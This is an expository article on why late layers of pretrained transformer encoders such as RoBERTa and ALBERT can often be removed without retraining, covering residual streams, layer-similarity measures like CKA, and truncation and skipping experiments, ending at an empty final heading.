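# Layer redundancy in pretrained transformers: why late layers can often be removed without further training, and what this shows about learned representations

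## Transformer layers, the residual stream and three ways to leave layers out

A transformer is a neural network that passes text through a stack of identically designed layers. Layer redundancy means that a trained transformer performs almost as well without some of those layers, most often the last ones. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) took a 12-layer RoBERTa model already trained to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative and removed its last four layers without further training. The full model scored 96.1 and the shortened one 95.5, so removing a third of the layers lost about six correct labels per thousand.

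Whether this result means that those four layers do nothing depends on what a layer does to the text passing through it, and on exactly what the researchers removed and retrained.

### One sentence through an encoder

RoBERTa is an encoder, a transformer that takes in a whole text at once and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of it. Its design copies BERT, an encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). A tokeniser first splits a text, such as the review "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely", into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). Each vocabulary entry has a learned vector, its embedding, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. BERT also adds a third, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two input texts. In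 the base size of BERT, each of these vectors has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "cold" contains no information from the other words in the review.

The layers supply that context. Each has two sublayers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced both with the original transformer. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "cold" with the key of every token in the sentence, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. Base BERT runs twelve such attention "heads" side by side in each layer. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. It expands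 the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768.

A layer, also called a block, is the two sublayers together. However, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, count each sublayer as a separate layer, which doubles the depth they report.

BERT places a special classification token, the CLS token, in front of every text. (RoBERTa has a start marker that does the same job, and researchers usually call it CLS too.) The CLS vector from the last layer goes to the output head, a small classifier that multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For two labels, that matrix holds 1,536 numbers, in a model with 110 million. The head receives no other vector from the last layer, so what layer 12 does to the vector for "soup" cannot affect the label, though what layer 11 does to it can,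 because the CLS token still attends to "soup" in layer 12. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that is missing from the final CLS vector.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and four encoders

These models learn in two stages. Pretraining uses large amounts of unlabelled text and an artificial task whose answers come from the text itself. Fine-tuning then attaches a new output head and adjusts all the model's parameters on labelled examples of the target task. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single cloud processor. They warn that the CLS token's vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

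BERT's main pretraining task is to fill in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens and replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol. Because the symbol never appears in real use, the program replaces another 10% of the chosen tokens with random words and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The model then predicts the original tokens from the words on both sides. BERT is also trained to judge whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept the architecture and the masked-word task but dropped the second task. It redrew the masks throughout training and used more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16.

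*ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's masked-word prediction and adds a harder task on pairs of passages. The model is given two consecutive passages, sometimes in swapped order, and trained to detect the swap. Lan, Chen and colleagues argued that BERT's version was too easy because a random passage can usually be recognised by its topic. All of ALBERT's layers also share one set of parameters. The large version has 24 layers but only 18 million parameters, compared with 334 million for the BERT model of the same depth. Removing its last layers therefore means applying the same function fewer times, without removing any layer-specific weights.

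In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a small masked-word model, the generator, to fill gaps with plausible guesses, so that "The soup was cold" might become "The soup was hot". The main model learns to classify every token as original or replaced. After pretraining, the generator is discarded and only the main model is fine-tuned. The main model has the same architecture as BERT, yet it performs badly without its last layers, which suggests that architecture alone does not determine whether late layers are removable. The pretraining tasks also differ. In masked-word prediction, the last layer's vectors must support a choice among tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, while in ELECTRA they must support a binary decision for each token.

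A decoder language model, such as GPT or Llama, has the same kind of layer, but each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token, using an output head that projects onto the whole vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues gave base BERT the same size as the first GPT so that the two could be compared, and describe them as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. Classifiers and language models differ more in what they must still get right after layers are removed than in their architecture. A shortened sentiment classifier has to stay on the correct side of one decision boundary, while a shortened language model has to rank a vocabulary for every token it writes.

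### The residual stream

A layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It adds something to them. Write xₗ for a token's vector as it enters layer l, and Fₗ for everything the layer computes:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

The added vector Fₗ(xₗ) is the layer's update. (Fₗ also depends on the other tokens' vectors, through attention; the notation leaves them out.) Applied twelve times, the rule gives

x₁₃ = x₁ + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + … + F₁₂(x₁₂)

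so the vector that reaches the output head is the original embedding plus twelve updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and what one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A layer whose update is tiny compared with the stream is a near-identity layer, with an output almost equal to its input.

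Real transformers complicate the sum with layer normalisation, an operation that shifts a vector's entries to mean zero, divides them by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. It keeps the numbers in a workable range. Designers have put it in two main places, and Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set them side by side:

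| Placement | Rule | Well-known models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)) | the original transformer, BERT, RoBERTa, the first GPT |
| Pre-norm | xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ)) | GPT-2, GPT-3, PaLM, Llama, ModernBERT |

Strictly, each rule applies once to the attention sublayer and once to the MLP, so a post-norm layer normalises the stream twice. ELECTRA inherits post-norm from BERT. Pre-norm became the usual choice for large language models because it trains more stably. Newer encoders also use it, and *BMFM-DNA* (2025) lists it among ModernBERT's changes from BERT. Some models mix the two approaches. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each sublayer's input, and also its output before adding that output to the stream.

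Where normalisation is placed determines how literally the stream can be read as a running sum. In a pre-norm model, the stream passes through unnormalised, and the sum above holds with each update computed from a normalised input. In a post-norm model, normalisation is applied to the stream itself, so every layer rescales what earlier layers contributed and the final vector is no longer a plain total. Elhage and colleagues, writing about decoders, set normalisation aside on the ground that it can mostly be folded into neighbouring weights. That approximation is looser for BERT and RoBERTa, the post-norm models in which removable late layers first attracted attention. In pre-norm models, the stream tends to grow with depth, by orders of magnitude in those discussed in *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), so a late update can be small relative to the stream without being small in absolute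 terms. *LayerRoPE* also describes recent designs that replace the plain sum, either by splitting the stream into several parallel ones or by learning how much of each earlier layer to include.

### Truncation, skipping and early exit

Layers can be left out because every layer takes in and returns vectors of the same size. Vaswani and colleagues kept that size at 512 throughout their model because vectors of different lengths cannot be added. In base BERT the size is 768 from the embeddings to the output head. Any layer's output can therefore be the input to any other layer or to the head.

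Truncation removes every layer after a chosen one. If a 12-layer classifier is cut after layer 8, the head receives x₉, the output of layer 8, instead of x₁₃. The first eight layers run exactly as before, so only the head receives input unlike what it was trained on. In a post-norm model, that input has at least been normalised, as the head's training inputs were. Pre-norm models have an extra normalisation just before the head, which a sensible truncation keeps. Researchers also use truncation to interpret decoders. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) projects the residual stream at every layer onto the vocabulary, treating each intermediate vector as if the last layer had produced it.

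Skipping leaves out one or more layers and keeps the layers after them. If layers 9 and 10 are skipped, layer 11 receives x₉ instead of x₁₁. In the plain residual rule, this amounts to setting two updates to zero, but it can do further damage because layers 11 and 12 now compute their own updates from an altered stream. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) point to this mismatch in their own experiments in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*. One of their patterns drops layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 of a 12-layer model, so four of the remaining layers each receive the output of the layer two places before them. They relied on later training to correct the mismatch.

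Early exit keeps all twelve layers and decides separately for each input how many to run. Usually, several of the layers are each followed by a small classifier, and the model stops at the first classifier that is confident enough. The review "Lovely staff" might exit after layer 4 and a sarcastic review after layer 12. This saves time on easy inputs, but as Sajjad and colleagues note, it saves no memory, because the whole model has to stay loaded for the hard ones. Truncation saves both time and memory, but it runs the same layers for every review. Early-exit models are also normally trained to make their intermediate layers usable, whereas the Yelp classifier had no such training.

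Matching sizes guarantee only that the model can still run after layers are removed. A matrix with 768 columns can multiply any vector of 768 numbers, including random ones. If the model still gives correct answers, that reflects what it learned, but how much it reveals depends on whether the model is trained further after the removal.

### How much training follows the removal

This test takes a head trained on x₁₃ and applies it to x₉ without further training. If the head still classifies the review correctly, it can use either vector, because x₉ already represents the review's sentiment along the directions the head uses. The test is demanding, and failure is hard to interpret because x₉ might hold the same information in a form the head can't use.

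Refitting only the head addresses that possibility. The eight remaining layers stay frozen while the small classifier is retrained, so if it succeeds, the information was already present at layer 8 in a form a simple classifier can use. Phang and colleagues ran both versions on the same fine-tuned models. They also refitted heads on encoders that had only been pretrained, to separate what fine-tuning added to a layer from what was already there.

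Retraining the whole shortened model gives it the most opportunity to recover from losing layers. Sajjad and colleagues did this by removing layers from the pretrained model and then fine-tuning the rest. A good score then shows that eight layers are enough to learn the task. It is only weak evidence about what layers 9 to 12 did in the original model, because the remaining layers may have learned to do the same things during fine-tuning. A claim that a model "keeps its accuracy without a third of its layers" can be based on any of these procedures, but the one without training gives the most direct evidence about the removed layers.

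Even then the inference from "removable" to "does nothing" has a gap in it. Phang and colleagues proposed that, thanks to the residual connections, late layers could learn a "no-op" once an earlier layer has in effect solved the task. That is one way to get their result. For a two-label linear head, let d be the difference between its "positive" row and its "negative" row, and ignore normalisation and any constant term. The model answers "positive" when d·x₁₃ is above zero, and

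d·x₁₃ = d·x₉ + d·(F₉(x₉) + F₁₀(x₁₀) + F₁₁(x₁₁) + F₁₂(x₁₂))

Truncation after layer 8 deletes the second term. The predicted label stays the same if the four updates are close to zero, if they are large but orthogonal to d, or if they push the margin in the same direction as the first term. Suppose a review has a margin of 3 at layer 8 and the last four layers raise it to 8. Removing those layers makes the model less confident, cutting the margin by more than half, but accuracy is unaffected because the label doesn't change.

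A layer is therefore redundant only relative to a given measure and dataset, meaning that removing it barely changes that measure on that data. If a layer can be removed in this sense, what can we conclude about the layer and about the representations the model has learned?

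## Comparing representations from layer to layer

Researchers can look for redundant layers without removing any. They run a set of texts through a trained model, save each layer's output vectors, and measure how similar they are from layer to layer, usually with cosine similarity or centred kernel alignment (CKA). If layers 9 to 12 of the Yelp classifier barely change the CLS vector, that would explain why the model still works without them. However, either score can be close to 1 for a layer that the model needs.

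### Cosine similarity and CKA

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To find near-identity layers, researchers compare a token's vector as it enters a layer with its vector as it leaves. Even a fairly large update can leave the similarity high. If the update is at right angles to the incoming vector and a third as long, the cosine similarity is 0.95.

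Cosine similarity compares vectors number by number, so it is little use when two models, or two distant layers, hold the same information in different coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for this purpose. It compares how two layers arrange a whole set of examples. Let X be a matrix with one row per example, holding the vectors from one layer, and let Y hold the vectors for the same examples from another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

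CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture: take the dot product of every pair of examples in the first layer, do the same in the second, and calculate the cosine between the two lists of dot products.

Suppose a layer represents four reviews with two numbers each. The first number is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The second is 1 for a review about food and −1 for one about staff. The four vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the output head uses the first number to predict sentiment. The table compares this layer with four possible later layers.

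| What the later layer holds | Its four vectors | CKA with the first layer | Accuracy of the same head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, rotated by a quarter turn | (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) | 1 | 50% |
| Both features, sentiment doubled | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 0.86 | 100% |
| Sentiment only | (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 0.71 | 100% |
| Topic only | (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.71 | chance |

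For the sentiment-only layer, XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal, so its norm is √32, or 5.66. YᵀY and YᵀX each have a single 4, so each has a norm of 4. The score is the squared norm of YᵀX divided by the product of the other two norms, which is 16 / (5.66 × 4), or 0.71. The topic-only layer gets the same score, even though it has lost everything the head uses.

The rotated layer scores 1 because rotation leaves every dot product between examples unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, since two training runs can store the same features in different neurons. CKA also stays the same if a layer multiplies all its vectors by the same number, and the centring step removes any constant vector that a layer adds to every example. In the earlier example, the last four layers raised a review's margin from 3 to 8. If they did so by multiplying every CLS vector by the same number, CKA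 would be exactly 1.

CKA changes when a layer stretches some directions more than others, as the doubled-sentiment row shows. Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that are unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, because such a score has the same value for every pair of full-rank representations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are examples. That would be a problem with 768-entry vectors and small validation sets.

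### Two blocks of similar layers

Phang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (12 layers), ALBERT-large-v2 (24 layers) and ELECTRA-base (12 layers) on each of twelve tasks: eight from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, plus Yelp reviews, yes/no questions (BoolQ) and two multiple-choice sets (HellaSwag and CosmosQA). Each run lasted up to 10,000 steps of four examples, or 40,000 examples in total. That is many passes through RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, but at most about a tenth of MNLI, a much larger dataset with a similar task. They then took the CLS vectors for each task's validation examples and calculated CKA for every pair of layers.

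They illustrated their comparisons with ALBERT on RTE. In the untuned model, neighbouring layers were very similar, and similarity fell gradually with distance between layers, with no sharp boundary. When they compared the fine-tuned model with the untuned one, the early layers matched, but the late layers resembled no layer of the original. Fine-tuning had evidently rearranged the late CLS vectors.

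The main result of Phang and colleagues was that the fine-tuned model's 24 layers formed two blocks, roughly the first ten and the last fourteen, with high similarity inside each block and low similarity between them. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice with different random seeds and found that the late layers of one run closely matched the late layers of the other. They attributed this to the two runs' shared starting point.

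Almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model showed the two blocks. The boundary was often sharper in RoBERTa, and Phang and colleagues suggested that ALBERT's shared parameters make it harder for the representation to change abruptly from one layer to the next. The late block led them to propose that late layers learn a no-op.

Such a block could also appear because all its layers separate the labels, even if each layer moves the vectors a long way. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving the original arrangement of the data. In an extreme case, a layer would put all positive reviews at one point and all negative reviews at another. Any two layers that do this have a CKA of exactly 1, wherever the points are and however far apart. Label separation would also help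 explain why two runs match, since they learn the same labels.

ELECTRA mostly lacked the two blocks. On many tasks, its late layers were dissimilar to one another up to the second-last layer. It showed only a faint block pattern on Yelp, SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are). Phang and colleagues suspected that the cause was its pretraining task, a yes/no decision about each token, and speculated that the resulting differences in its representations persist through fine-tuning. This explanation is plausible, but they compared three released models and did not vary the pretraining task while holding everything else fixed.

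### Which layers fine-tuning changes

In earlier work, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks. For each attention head, the study flattened the table of weights into a vector and took the cosine similarity between the two versions. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates.

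Kovaleva and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind BERT's improved scores. Fine-tuning raised the scores by 35.9 points on average, but this is a difference between whole models, one of which had no training on the task, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from any particular layer.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, looked at vectors instead of attention weights. They used representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA: calculate the cosine between every pair of tokens in each model, then correlate the two sets of cosines. Their sample was 5,000 random tokens, not just CLS tokens. How deep the changes went depended on the task:

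| Fine-tuning task | Where BERT-base departs from its pretrained version |
|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Mostly at the very top; the second-last layer still scores 0.84 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | After layer 7, steeply |
| Dependency parsing (find the grammatical links between words) | From layers 4 and 5 |

To test whether these changes mattered, Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers at their pretrained values and fine-tuned the rest. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers could change. SQuAD performance dropped noticeably when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing needed even more trainable layers. These results match the similarity scores on where the model has to adapt. They also make it hard to call the top layers redundant, because the last two were the ones that most needed to change on MNLI. Merchant and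 colleagues suggest that part of the pattern arises because gradients shrink as they pass down from the loss, so the layers nearest the output change most in any case.

The 0.84 for MNLI seems to conflict with Phang and colleagues' finding that late fine-tuned layers resemble nothing in the untuned model, but the two studies used different models and scores and measured different things. Merchant and colleagues calculated the 0.84 on Wikipedia sentences. When they switched to MNLI's own sentence pairs, the fine-tuned model differed from the original much more. They also averaged over all kinds of token, while the MNLI head reads only the CLS vector. Fine-tuning can rearrange the CLS vectors for one task's inputs and leave most other vectors much as they were.

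### Similar layers in language models and vision encoders

Blocks can form without fine-tuning. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) calculated CKA between the layers of pretrained decoder language models. On a set of science questions, OPT models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had fairly uniform similarity across all layers, but the 13-billion-parameter model had one block from about layer 5 to layer 20 and another from 25 to 40. On Wikipedia text, blocks appeared at 1.3 billion parameters, so the same model can show blocks on one dataset and none on another.

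*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found high CKA between early and late layers in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. These models showed no clear stages, whereas convolutional networks, the older design for images, did. To test where the uniformity came from, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the residual connections missing from one layer. Representations before that layer then bore little resemblance to those after it. Part of the similarity in an ordinary vision transformer therefore comes from the residual stream carrying earlier vectors forward.

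Other vision transformers do show blocks. *ViT-Split* (2025) found early and late groups of layers in the CKA maps of several large pretrained models, and *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) describes blocks in maps of cosine similarity for both self-supervised and supervised models. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) compared each layer's input with its output in five vision transformers and found that the amount of redundancy depended on the architecture. Redundancy was most pronounced in DINOv2, a 40-layer model trained without labels. These results do not support a general rule that the similar layers are the late ones.

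### How the scores can mislead

A few very large values can determine the cosine between two vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared random pairs of tokens within each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, another pretrained transformer, and split each cosine into the contributions of its 768 dimensions. A single dimension supplied 88% of the average cosine in layer 11 of BERT, and two dimensions supplied 92% in the last layer of RoBERTa. The imbalance was greater in the last layer of XLNet, where one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two such vectors that matched only in that dimension would have a cosine of about 0.99.

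These dimensions affect the model's predictions much less than they affect the similarity score. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed, though the gap between the two effects was smaller in BERT. They also found that the largest values tend to stay in the same dimension from layer to layer, because the residual stream carries them forward. Their main tests compared tokens within a layer, but the same dimensions should also raise the cosine between a layer's input and its output, and could hide a useful change in the other 767 numbers. A remedy is to standardise each dimension to mean zero and standard deviation one before comparing.

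The problem is especially severe for CLS vectors. A classifier's CLS token is in the first position, and in layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, the first-position vectors of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. CKA is less affected because it subtracts the average vector before comparing. However, it still gives most weight to the directions that vary most, which may not be the ones the classification head uses.

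Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that a large change in CKA need not mean a large change in behaviour. In the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, they shifted the vectors of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted vectors fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of either set correctly. Moving just one of the 10,000 image vectors far enough also lowered CKA sharply.

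Davari and colleagues trained a network to change its CKA heatmap while keeping its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the heatmap look like a Christmas tree, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. They say that some of the changes they studied may seldom occur in practice, but they also point to a case that arose without such manipulation. Earlier researchers had found blocks of similar late layers in large image classifiers and later traced them to a few dominant images. Phang and colleagues' paper includes no comparable check for dominant examples.

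When judging layer redundancy, a misleadingly high CKA score is a greater danger than a misleadingly low one. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound for small changes in which the drop in CKA is proportional to the square of the change, so a layer that alters its input by a few per cent barely lowers the score. Davari and colleagues also cite evidence that deleting the directions in which a representation varies least can make information much harder to read from it without noticeably lowering CKA. A late layer that made small but decisive corrections to the representations of borderline reviews could therefore appear to do almost nothing.

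Small datasets also inflate CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard version approaches 1 when each vector has more numbers than there are examples, even if the data are random. For independent random vectors of p numbers, the expected score over n examples is roughly p/(n + p). With 300 examples, about the size of RTE's validation set, and ALBERT-large's 1,024-number vectors, the expected score is 0.77. Real vectors vary in far fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller. The bias also tends to raise scores across the whole heatmap, so it is unlikely to explain two blocks with low similarity between them.

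A comparison of CLS vectors leaves out all the other tokens. Raghu and colleagues measured how much of each vector came from the residual connection and how much from the layer's own update. In the first half of their vision transformer, the CLS vector passed through mostly unchanged while the patch vectors received large updates. In the second half, the reverse was true. Someone who looked only at CLS vectors would conclude that the early layers did very little. A text classifier's late layers can likewise affect the label through tokens other than CLS.

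### From similar layers to removable ones

Despite these faults, similarity can be a good guide to which layers can be removed. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested this on three transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. They deleted each possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 in all, measured how much the errors grew, and checked whether the similarity between a run's input and output predicted the increase. In one of the models, the correlation was above 0.9 for cosine similarity and about 0.9 for CKA, and CKA came closer to the actual size of the increase.

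This makes similarity useful for drawing up a shortlist of layers to remove. Zhang and colleagues calculated CKA from one run of the intact model per scene, whereas measuring the damage directly required testing more than a thousand shortened versions. But they could trust the shortlist only because they had also made the deletions. In another of the three models, CKA became a worse guide once they removed more than 16 of the 48 layers. Most of the removable layers were also near the input, which nobody could have inferred from the blocks in RoBERTa. There is less evidence for text encoders. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little research on whether similar representations go with similar behaviour. One study it covers, on BERT and image classifiers, found that CKA tracked changes in behaviour less well than a simpler method that rotates one set of vectors onto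 the other and measures the remaining distance.

Phang and colleagues based a hypothesis on the late block, then tested it by truncation. High CKA between two layers makes it more likely that the same head will work on both, but doesn't guarantee it. The rotated layer in the table has a CKA of 1, yet the head is right half the time. ELECTRA's low scores don't guarantee failure either, since the same classifier still worked when Davari and colleagues shifted a class and CKA was near 0.

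## Removing layers from fine-tuned encoders without further training

Phang and colleagues based a prediction on the block of similar late layers they had found. If the last few layers of a fine-tuned classifier produce nearly the same CLS vectors, the output head should give nearly the same answers from any of them. To test this, they truncated fine-tuned models after each layer in turn and measured the task score. The prediction held for RoBERTa and ALBERT on many tasks but failed badly for ELECTRA.

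### Three versions of the truncation test

The test has three versions, which differ in whether the encoder and the head had any training on the task. The table describes each version for a cut after layer 8.

| Encoder | Output head | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task | Unchanged | Layer 8 already holds the answer in the form the head uses |
| Fine-tuned on the task | Refitted to layer 8 | Layer 8 holds the answer in some form that a small classifier can use |
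| Pretrained only | Fitted to layer 8 | Pretraining alone put the answer there |

Phang and colleagues label these UNTUNED, TUNED and TUNEDORIG. UNTUNED means only that the head gets no further training after the cut; the encoder has still been fine-tuned as usual.

The improvement in score from refitting the head shows how much of the damage came from a mismatch between the original head and the form of the CLS vector, as with the rotated layer in the CKA example. If refitting doesn't help, the CLS vector at that depth either lacks the answer or holds it in a form too complicated for a small classifier. Other tokens' vectors may still contain the answer, because a later layer can bring information into the CLS vector through attention.

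Comparing the fine-tuned encoder with the pretrained one shows what fine-tuning added, but it can understate what pretraining contributed. RoBERTa is pretrained only to fill in masked words, so its pretraining doesn't teach the start token's vector to summarise a text. A low score for the pretrained encoder may mean only that the useful information is in the other tokens.

### RoBERTa and ALBERT

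The late layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT scored about as well with the unchanged head as with a refitted one, and about as well as the full model. On Yelp, removing the last four layers lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.5%, which increased mistakes from 39 to 45 per thousand reviews, or by about 15%. ALBERT could lose a larger fraction of its 24 layers. It applies the same parameters at every layer, so a possible reason is that the CLS vector settles well before the last one.

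Encoders without fine-tuning did far worse at every depth, even with a head fitted to each layer. Fine-tuning therefore put the answer into the middle layers' CLS vectors, although the training loss came only from the last layer's output. The result shows that a model adapted to sentiment classification can compute its answer before RoBERTa's last four layers, but it doesn't show that those layers were already redundant after pretraining.

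A model can also give different answers after layers are removed and still get a similar score. If removing four layers made 20 correct labels in every thousand wrong and corrected 14 wrong ones, the score would fall by 0.6 points. It would fall by the same amount if six correct labels became wrong and none were corrected. Phang and colleagues compare total scores, so their result is compatible with either case.

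### ELECTRA

With the unchanged head, ELECTRA scored extremely poorly after almost any cut. Refitting the head helped much less than it would have if the only problem were a change of coordinates. The score still fell quickly after the removal of one or two layers. ELECTRA's last layers evidently add information to the CLS vector that was not there before, at least not in a form a small classifier could use.

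Later work gives more support to Phang and colleagues' suspicion that the pretraining task is the cause. In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder (2024) cut pretrained encoders at each depth and fine-tuned what remained to rate how similar two sentences are. They averaged each sentence's token vectors, compared the two averages by cosine similarity and measured how well the results correlated with human ratings. BERT's scores rose more or less steadily with depth, while ELECTRA's rose up to layer 9 and then fell sharply, leaving the full model 11.3 points below the one that ended at layer 9.

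This result is compatible with the truncation test, in which ELECTRA did better without its last three layers, because Rep and colleagues trained each shortened model after the cut and Phang and colleagues did not. Both results make sense if ELECTRA's last layers are specialised for detecting replaced tokens. Those layers would then be a poor starting point for judging sentence similarity, but a classifier fine-tuned with them in place would still come to depend on them.

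Several comparisons suggest that replaced-token detection causes the late drop. DeBERTaV3, a different encoder with the same pretraining task, showed a similar drop. ELECTRA's generator, the small model that predicts masked words during pretraining, did not. It scored 82.6, against 82.7 for BERT, with less than a third of BERT's parameters. However, the generator is also much smaller than the main ELECTRA model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. When Rep and colleagues trained the main model further on masked words, the drop shrank. They also repeated the experiment with randomly initialised models, which all behaved alike, so the architecture and tokeniser are unlikely to be responsible.

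### Skipping and reordering layers

Truncation can only test layers at the end, so Phang and colleagues took RoBERTa models fully fine-tuned on some of the tasks and skipped every possible run of consecutive layers, again without further training. A 12-layer model has 78 such runs, ranging from single layers to the whole stack.

Skipping any one layer made little or no difference in many cases. The main exception was layer 1, whose removal greatly reduced performance on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), STS-B and CosmosQA. Layer 1 is the only layer that receives the bare embeddings, which contain no information about neighbouring tokens. Without it, layer 2 receives vectors unlike any it received in training, and this affects the input to every later layer.

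Skipping longer runs of layers did more harm, by an amount that depended on the task. On MNLI and RTE, skipping more than two consecutive layers in the middle greatly lowered performance. On SST-2, the damage was smaller until the run reached three or four layers. SST-2 may tolerate longer runs because it is easier, though three tasks are too few to establish this. MNLI and RTE require the model to relate two sentences, whereas a single word such as "lovely" often reveals the sentiment of a film review. Runs near the end could be longer without much loss, which agrees with the truncation results.

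The grid also shows why adding up the effects of removing single layers doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing several. A model may work without any one of three middle layers but can still fail when all three are removed.

Encoder layers tolerate being in the wrong order, which partly explains why the remaining layers tolerate an altered input when others are removed. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on a subset of MNLI, where it reached 80.1% accuracy, and then swapped layers without retraining. Swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by only 2% on average. They then kept some layers in place and shuffled the rest, testing 100 random orders for each number of fixed layers. Accuracy fell steadily as more layers moved, but median accuracy fell to chance only when three or fewer layers stayed in place.

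BERT's layers can evidently do something useful with inputs from a depth they weren't trained on, but they are not interchangeable. When Zhao and colleagues built models from twelve copies of a single fine-tuned layer, accuracy fell to chance.

The limit on removing layers from the end is clearer in speech encoders. Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2024), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, deleted layers from four models that recognise which of 35 words a one-second recording contains. All four had two blocks of similar layers, and the late block consisted of the last four or five layers. Deleting from the end worked as long as part of the late block remained, but accuracy collapsed once the whole block was gone. Accuracy usually also collapsed when they deleted from the front and removed the whole early block, although the largest wavLM model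 failed after losing only half of it. One late layer may be able to replace its neighbours, but the model still has to convert the early kind of representation into the late kind.

Dorszewski and colleagues could delete 25–42% of the layers and keep 95% of the original accuracy by choosing the layers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs. For a model that starts at 98.3% accuracy, this means a drop to about 93.4%, or nearly four times as many errors. The task is also easy, since a linear classifier with no transformer layers before it reached 79%.

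### Confidence, shifted data and token-level tasks

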